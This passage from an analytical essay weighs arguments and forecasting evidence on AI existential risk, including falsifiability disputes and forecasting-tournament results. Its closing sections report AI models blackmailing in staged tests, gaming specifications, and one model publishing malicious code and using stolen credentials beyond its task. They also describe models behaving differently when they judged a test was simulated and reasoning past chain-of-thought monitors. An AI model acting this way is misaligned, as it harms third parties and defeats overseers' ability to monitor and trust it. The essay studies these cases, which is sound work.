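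An older version of the objection comes from David Hume, who held that people learn what causes what from experience and not from reasoning alone. Nobody has experience of a superintelligence, so a follower of Hume should distrust anyone who is very sure how it would behave, including anyone very sure it would be harmless. This supports wider error bars on everybody's estimate.

But wider error bars can raise an estimate. Suppose a reader who puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% decides that the right figure is equally likely to be 0.5%, 5% or 50%. Her credence should then be the average, 18.5%. To end up lower, she needs another reason to think catastrophe unlikely, such as the safety record of earlier technologies.

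She could decline to give a number, but she may still have to decide what to do. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned about the launch without large statistical trials to draw on. Probabilities in such cases are imprecise and contested, but people still have to work with them when doing nothing is also a choice.

### The demand for testable predictions

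Some critics think a theory of AI catastrophe deserves little credence until it makes testable predictions. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make this objection to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. All three critics run Mechanize, an AI company that ultimately aims to enable the automation of all valuable work. In the comments on a repost of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett acknowledged that he stands to profit from his views far more than Yudkowsky does from his, but said he formed them before he could profit from them. He also described himself as one of very few people who have engaged deeply with the arguments for AI risk and still work to speed AI up. If he is right, that supports the suspicion that less work has gone into the case against AI risk.

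Yudkowsky and Soares claim that AI systems trained by anything like current methods will end up with preferences alien to ours, and that once powerful enough, these systems will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Barnett and colleagues want the theory to predict something about weaker systems, though they agree it would be unreasonable to ask for an example of a murderous superintelligence. Millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting against them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this is weak evidence, because companies train chatbots to seem friendly whatever is going on inside. Barnett and colleagues object that one could defend any suspicion this way. For example, one could argue that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be planning to poison the office, since most of the conceivable motives for sharing food aren't generous.

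The cookie example is persuasive because everyone knows that coworkers almost never poison each other. A large part of the dispute is over whether AI has a similar record to rely on. Barnett and colleagues point to cars, planes and electricity, which became safer as people used them and fixed the problems they noticed. Yudkowsky and Soares think this won't work for superintelligence, because engineers have to get it right before a system is strong enough to kill everyone, and they get only one try. Their critics expect a long intermediate period when AI systems are about as hard to control as Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which can't take over the world.

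The critics also discuss six kinds of misbehaviour that Yudkowsky and Soares list as evidence for alien drives, including blackmail in tests, cheating on coding tasks and antisemitic rants. They reply that all six are recognisably human, and so fit a theory of "human drives" better. This reply is hard to reconcile with calling the alien-drives theory unfalsifiable. If these cases favour human drives over alien ones, the two theories make different predictions, and the cases are evidence against the alien one.

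Barnett and colleagues' criticism of how Yudkowsky and Soares have treated evidence is stronger. They say the two failed to predict that systems as capable as today's would be easy to make friendly, and then maintained that their theory had always allowed for it. If a theory allows for either result, seeing one of them shouldn't make its defenders more confident.

Readers of the repost disagreed about whether alien drives matter. In a comment on *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Tristan Katz wrote that a superintelligent human with ordinary selfish preferences would be dangerous too, and that the critics should have answered the best version of the argument. Yarrow Bouchard replied that this was a different argument from the one in the book and needed to be evaluated separately. It may well be a better argument, but the example of the twenty people searching for a convincing case applies to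 a reader who adopts it only because the first one met objections.

### Whether falsifiability is symmetric

Barnett made a similar complaint in 2024, in the comments on *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, a post from Yudkowsky and Soares's institute. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, posted a reply after discussing it with him in person. He thinks calling a theory unfalsifiable only makes sense as shorthand for saying that it makes the same predictions as a rival. In that case, the rival is equally unfalsifiable. If the pessimist and the optimist both expect helpful chatbots, then helpful chatbots are not evidence for either view. The optimist should say that he found catastrophe unlikely to begin with and has seen nothing to change his mind.

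The reply is that a claim can be falsifiable, in the usual sense, even when its negation isn't. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. A single catastrophe would refute "AI will never cause a catastrophe", but no number of safe years would refute "AI will cause a catastrophe one day", because the catastrophe could still be on its way. Adding a deadline, like Carlsmith's 2070, makes the second claim falsifiable, but the test then comes too late to be useful.

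An example with probabilities helps show what each side has right. Suppose a pessimistic theory gives a 90% chance that the next AI model will behave well in testing, and an optimistic theory gives 95%. Neither result would contradict either theory, but both results should change how much we believe each one. Someone who gives the pessimistic theory a 20% credence and the optimistic one 80% should lower the first to about 19% if the model behaves well and raise it to about 33% if it behaves badly. Any support for one theory counts against the other, as Kokotajlo's view implies, but good behaviour is only weak evidence against the pessimistic theory here. If that theory had given good behaviour only a 50% chance, the same person's credence in it should fall to about 12% after a good result and rise to about 71% after a bad one. Barnett can fairly ask a very confident pessimist for predictions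 that differ this much from an optimist's.

Yudkowsky has answered that endpoints can be easier to predict than the steps leading to them. Commenters on *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* offered examples, such as a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute. Nobody can say when it will decay, but it will almost certainly have done so within an hour. Barnett accepted that such cases exist. He said chemists have strong evidence and theory that reactions settle into an equilibrium, but he had seen no comparable reason to expect a particular outcome from advanced AI. Another commenter noted that climate scientists can't forecast the weather on a given day, but that anyone who predicts the climate of 2100 will nearly always have predictions for 2040 and 2070 too.

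In the same discussion, the AI researcher Alex Turner, who comments as TurnTrout, noted that MIRI's researchers seemed to have grown more confident over the years. Turner argued that if observations had made them more confident, then by the expected-credence rule the opposite observations should have made them less confident, so their theory must have been making predictions. Someone replied that mathematicians, like Pettigrew's logic student, learn things without observing anything new. But readers of the case for AI catastrophe can't check its premises the way mathematicians check one another's proofs.

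A person can meet the demand for predictions and still expect a catastrophe. Kokotajlo was among the most worried of Carlsmith's reviewers, but Barnett didn't call his views unfalsifiable, because Kokotajlo had repeatedly made detailed predictions about the next several years.

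## What forecasting studies and the behaviour of AI systems since 2023 show

If the arguments about AI risk are good enough to move careful people, a long debate should bring two groups who disagree closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 and published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts. Recruitment started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. For eight weeks the two groups read background material, debated online and met one-to-one on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant 31.

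At the start of the debate, the median skeptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. The debate contributed little to this small convergence. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were beginning to react to it. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said the policy response was why.

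Each group could summarise the other's best arguments well, so they didn't simply misunderstand each other. The institute had picked people who disagreed strongly, and they may have been harder to persuade than an undecided reader. But it had seen much the same result in a larger tournament in 2022, which did not select only people at the two extremes. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters there had four months and an incentive to share their best arguments, and that neither side materially moved the other.

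The 2023 figures aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's 5%. The study's definition of catastrophe covered only human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion. If AI systems permanently took control but left billions of people alive, Carlsmith would probably call it a catastrophe, although it would fall outside the study's definition.

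### What would change their minds

The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that leading models can work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. The table gives each group's median answers to this question and four others. People answered some of these questions in ten minutes or less.

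| Event by 2030 | Skeptics: chance it happens | Skeptics: risk if it does | Concerned: chance it happens | Concerned: risk if it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds these abilities | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| Theorists find a solution to alignment that most experts accept | 5% | 0.10% | 5% | 2% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 0.10% | 20% | 6% |
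| The median superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least 5% | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Corporate investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level | 5% | 0.05% | 12% | 10% |

The skeptics said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them but theoretical arguments didn't, and their estimates were consistent with this. A positive finding from METR would raise the median skeptic's estimate tenfold, but only from 0.1% to 1%, and they thought such a finding very unlikely. Under the expected-credence rule, someone at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 1%, so they had to consider the finding at least fairly unlikely. The institute calculated that learning the answer to one of its best questions would, on average, close only about 1.2 percentage points of a 22.7-point gap.

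In the second row, a theoretical solution to alignment would lower the concerned group's estimate to 2% but leave the median skeptic's unchanged. The skeptics' estimate could still have fallen, since a collapse in investment would halve it. So the skeptics seem to distrust abstract argument consistently, discounting reassuring theory as well as alarming theory.

Both groups relied on other people's opinions as well as evidence about AI. Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Deferring to good forecasters is sensible when they have looked at something new. But if every superforecaster is waiting for the others to become worried, they could all keep their estimates at 0.1% for longer than the evidence justifies. The concerned group has the same problem when it defers to alignment researchers.

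### Where each side starts

Each group thought the other side's outcome required a long chain of events. The skeptics listed everything that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100. The concerned participants replied that survival requires many things to go right, as Soares had told Carlsmith. The groups differed more in how far they trusted this kind of reasoning and in what they believed beforehand.

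The skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from what has often happened when a more intelligent species arrives. Large mammals, for example, died out on most continents after humans spread across the world.

These starting points matter most to someone who distrusts arguments. In the formula from Ord and colleagues, the starting point is the risk a person would assume if the argument were unsound. Suppose an argument implies a 50% risk, and two people each give it a 5% chance of being sound. If one would otherwise put the risk at 0.1% and the other at 20%, their estimates are 2.6% and 21.5%. If both then dismiss the argument completely, their estimates return to 0.1% and 20%, and the second person's estimate goes from about eight times the first's to 200 times.

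The median skeptic's final estimate was 0.12%. By the same formula, they can have put the chance that an argument implying a 50% risk is sound at no more than 0.24%, and lower if they saw any other danger from AI. A general distrust of long arguments doesn't obviously justify such a confident rejection.

Neither starting point comes directly from observation. The record of slow change includes no machines more capable than people, and the record of species includes no case of a weaker species designing a stronger one, as Carlsmith pointed out about chimpanzees. People have to argue about which record is more relevant, but they can check the facts in each. For example, one concerned participant lowered their forecast after learning more about how often other species died out once humans arrived.

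Commenters on the institute's summary disagreed about what the skeptics' resistance shows. One suggested that the concerned group relies on long arguments because it is predicting a break with history, and anyone doing that has to explain why the future will be different. Another accepted this but said that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong. This commenter thought that if an argument fails to persuade smart people chosen for their forecasting record, it probably isn't strong enough to be an exception.

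This is a good reason for a concerned person to lower their estimate somewhat. How far they should lower it depends on whether people who forecast well on other subjects also forecast well on AI, and the 2022 tournament now provides some evidence on that.

### The forecasts that have come due

The tournament had 169 participants and 172 questions, 38 of which had answers by mid-2025. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared those answers with the forecasts. Both groups, superforecasters and experts, had underestimated AI progress, but superforecasters had underestimated it more.

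| What AI systems achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Actual score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Actual score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
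| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts assigned each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. These results aren't independent, because rapid progress in language models helps to explain all of them. Multiplying the four ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but this would treat the results as four separate surprises when they are closer to one.

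Across all the resolved questions, the experts and the superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, the experts more so. The experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the real price was $7.50. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but were closer to the truth only on AI.

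Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. This supports the skeptics' belief that the world usually changes slowly, but expecting slow change was most clearly wrong for AI.

Accuracy on these questions had almost no relationship to views about long-term risk, so comparing the two sides' short-term records can't settle the dispute. This isn't very surprising, because the resolved AI questions were about how capable systems would become, and the two groups in the 2023 study hardly disagreed about that in the long run. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks.

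The two groups disagreed much more about what would follow, and when. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction or another very bad outcome, such as the loss of half the population, within the next thousand years. The concerned group gave 40%. The skeptics' low estimate for 2100 therefore depends partly on timing. If AI develops faster than they expected, some of the risk they assigned to later centuries should move into this one.

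A new model's capability alone should not change everyone's beliefs about AI risk by the same amount. GPT-6 was hypothetical in Carlsmith's calculation but now exists. By his reasoning, its capability should change little for someone who already expected it to be "scary smart". A forecaster who gave only a 2.3% chance to a gold-medal performance by 2025 had already been surprised by AI progress before GPT-6, and has more to reconsider.

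### From toy examples to real computers

Evidence about power-seeking bears more directly on the arguments than test scores do, but there was very little of it in 2023. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) found strong evidence only for specification gaming, in which a system satisfies its goal as literally stated but not as intended. In one well-known case, OpenAI rewarded an AI player in a boat-racing game for hitting targets along the course. The AI learned to steer the boat in circles, crashing and catching fire, because that scored more points than finishing the race.

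The evidence was weaker for goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it in other situations. Researchers trained one agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. Hadshar found no cases of goal misgeneralisation causing harm in the real world, and no public examples of misaligned power-seeking. Some language models had written that they wanted power or didn't want to be shut down, but they could have been imitating text from their training data.

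Hadshar judged the conceptual case for power-seeking to be stronger than the empirical one, partly because of mathematical results that Thorstad thinks prove less than people claim. She also interviewed six researchers who work on existential risk from AI, and several said that observations were only a small part of why they worried. One gave theory perhaps 60% of the weight and examples 40%, but admitted to "pulling this out of the air a little bit". Hadshar concluded that it was hard to be very confident either that misaligned power-seeking posed a large existential risk or that it posed none.

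By 2025, AI models had resorted to blackmail, though only in scenarios that researchers had staged. In 2026, models attacked real computers. Anthropic described four such incidents that September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In each, testers had asked a version of its model Claude to break into a machine and retrieve secret information. They told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but they had set up the test wrongly and Claude was online.

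The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which planted malicious code on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. It needed an email address to open an account there, and a phone number to get the address. It tried to pay for the number with other people's payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it used a free disposable email service to open the account and published the code. Fifteen systems installed the code, and Mythos 5 used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database.

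This looks a lot like the behaviour predicted by the argument that power helps with almost any objective. Nobody told the model to look for money or a phone number, and it did so because they would help with its task. But the task was to break into a computer, so the testers had partly asked it to gain access to machines. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had goals beyond the exercise, worked with other AI agents or tried to evade oversight in any of the incidents.

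The incidents bear most directly on Carlsmith's third premise, about how hard it is to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways. Anthropic had not found misalignment this severe in its checks before release. There is also some support for Carlsmith's hope in 2021 that training against visible misbehaviour would help a lot. When Anthropic recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. That is real progress, but 30% is still a high rate for such a harmful action.

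They are weaker evidence for the first premise. The models worked for 10 to 34 hours on each attempt, which shows that they can make and carry out long plans, but not that they outperform the best humans. As for the fourth premise, the models did real harm, including deleting a company's records, but nothing close to $1 trillion of damage. They were also running without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models.

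The last two premises, on which much of the disagreement depends, remain almost untested. No AI system has come close to disempowering humanity, so nobody has seen whether people could stop one that was trying. There is only a little evidence about how institutions respond to smaller failures. The UK AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how, after agents in one of its own tests acted against real people, the institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, tightened its controls on internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work. This fits Carlsmith's expectation that failures bring corrections better than Soares's doubt that people would learn from them, although tightening a test is much easier than recalling a profitable product.

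The METR question from 2023 stays open until the end of 2030, and the Anthropic incidents don't meet its conditions. Mythos 5 did try to acquire resources, with mixed success, but Anthropic reports no model copying itself or resisting shutdown. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate the incidents independently. If METR or a similar group reports all three abilities, the concerned group will have given that result 25 times the probability the skeptics did. That would be a reason to trust the concerned group's other forecasts more, though it is unclear how far this should extend to a forecast for 2100.

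Evidence that both sides accept may not bring their forecasts closer. Suppose they agree that incidents like these are twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The median skeptic should then move from 0.12% to 0.24%, and the median concerned participant from 20% to 33%. Both would have updated correctly, but the gap between them would have grown from about 20 percentage points to 33. Moving the skeptic to 20% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200.

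### When the model may know it is a test

Good behaviour is weak evidence of safety if a dangerous system would probably have behaved well too. A dangerous system is more likely to behave well in a test if it can recognise the test. Suppose a person thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is unsafe. A safe model passes a certain test 99% of the time, and an unsafe model that can't recognise the test passes 50% of the time. If the model passes, the person should lower their estimate from 20% to about 11%. But if an unsafe model would recognise the test 90% of the time, and always pass when it did, it would pass 95% of the time overall. A pass should then lower the estimate only to about 19%.

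Bad behaviour can also be hard to interpret. In Anthropic's recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, the two newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. This doesn't show that they would do the same in a real setting, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the 30% figure to the real world.

Mythos 5 had also said repeatedly that it was in a simulation. Anthropic largely accepted this as the explanation in July 2026 but had changed its mind by September. Researchers had rerun the model from various points in the incident, adding clearer signs that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but it carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same signs without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded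 that the model's reasoning had been biased towards whatever let it continue, and that the company should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model said.

Anthropic tested new monitors that read what a model writes while it works, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to judge that nothing real was at stake. Other safeguards would have blocked it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. If that continues, a year without alarming results will be weaker evidence of safety than it would have been in 2023.
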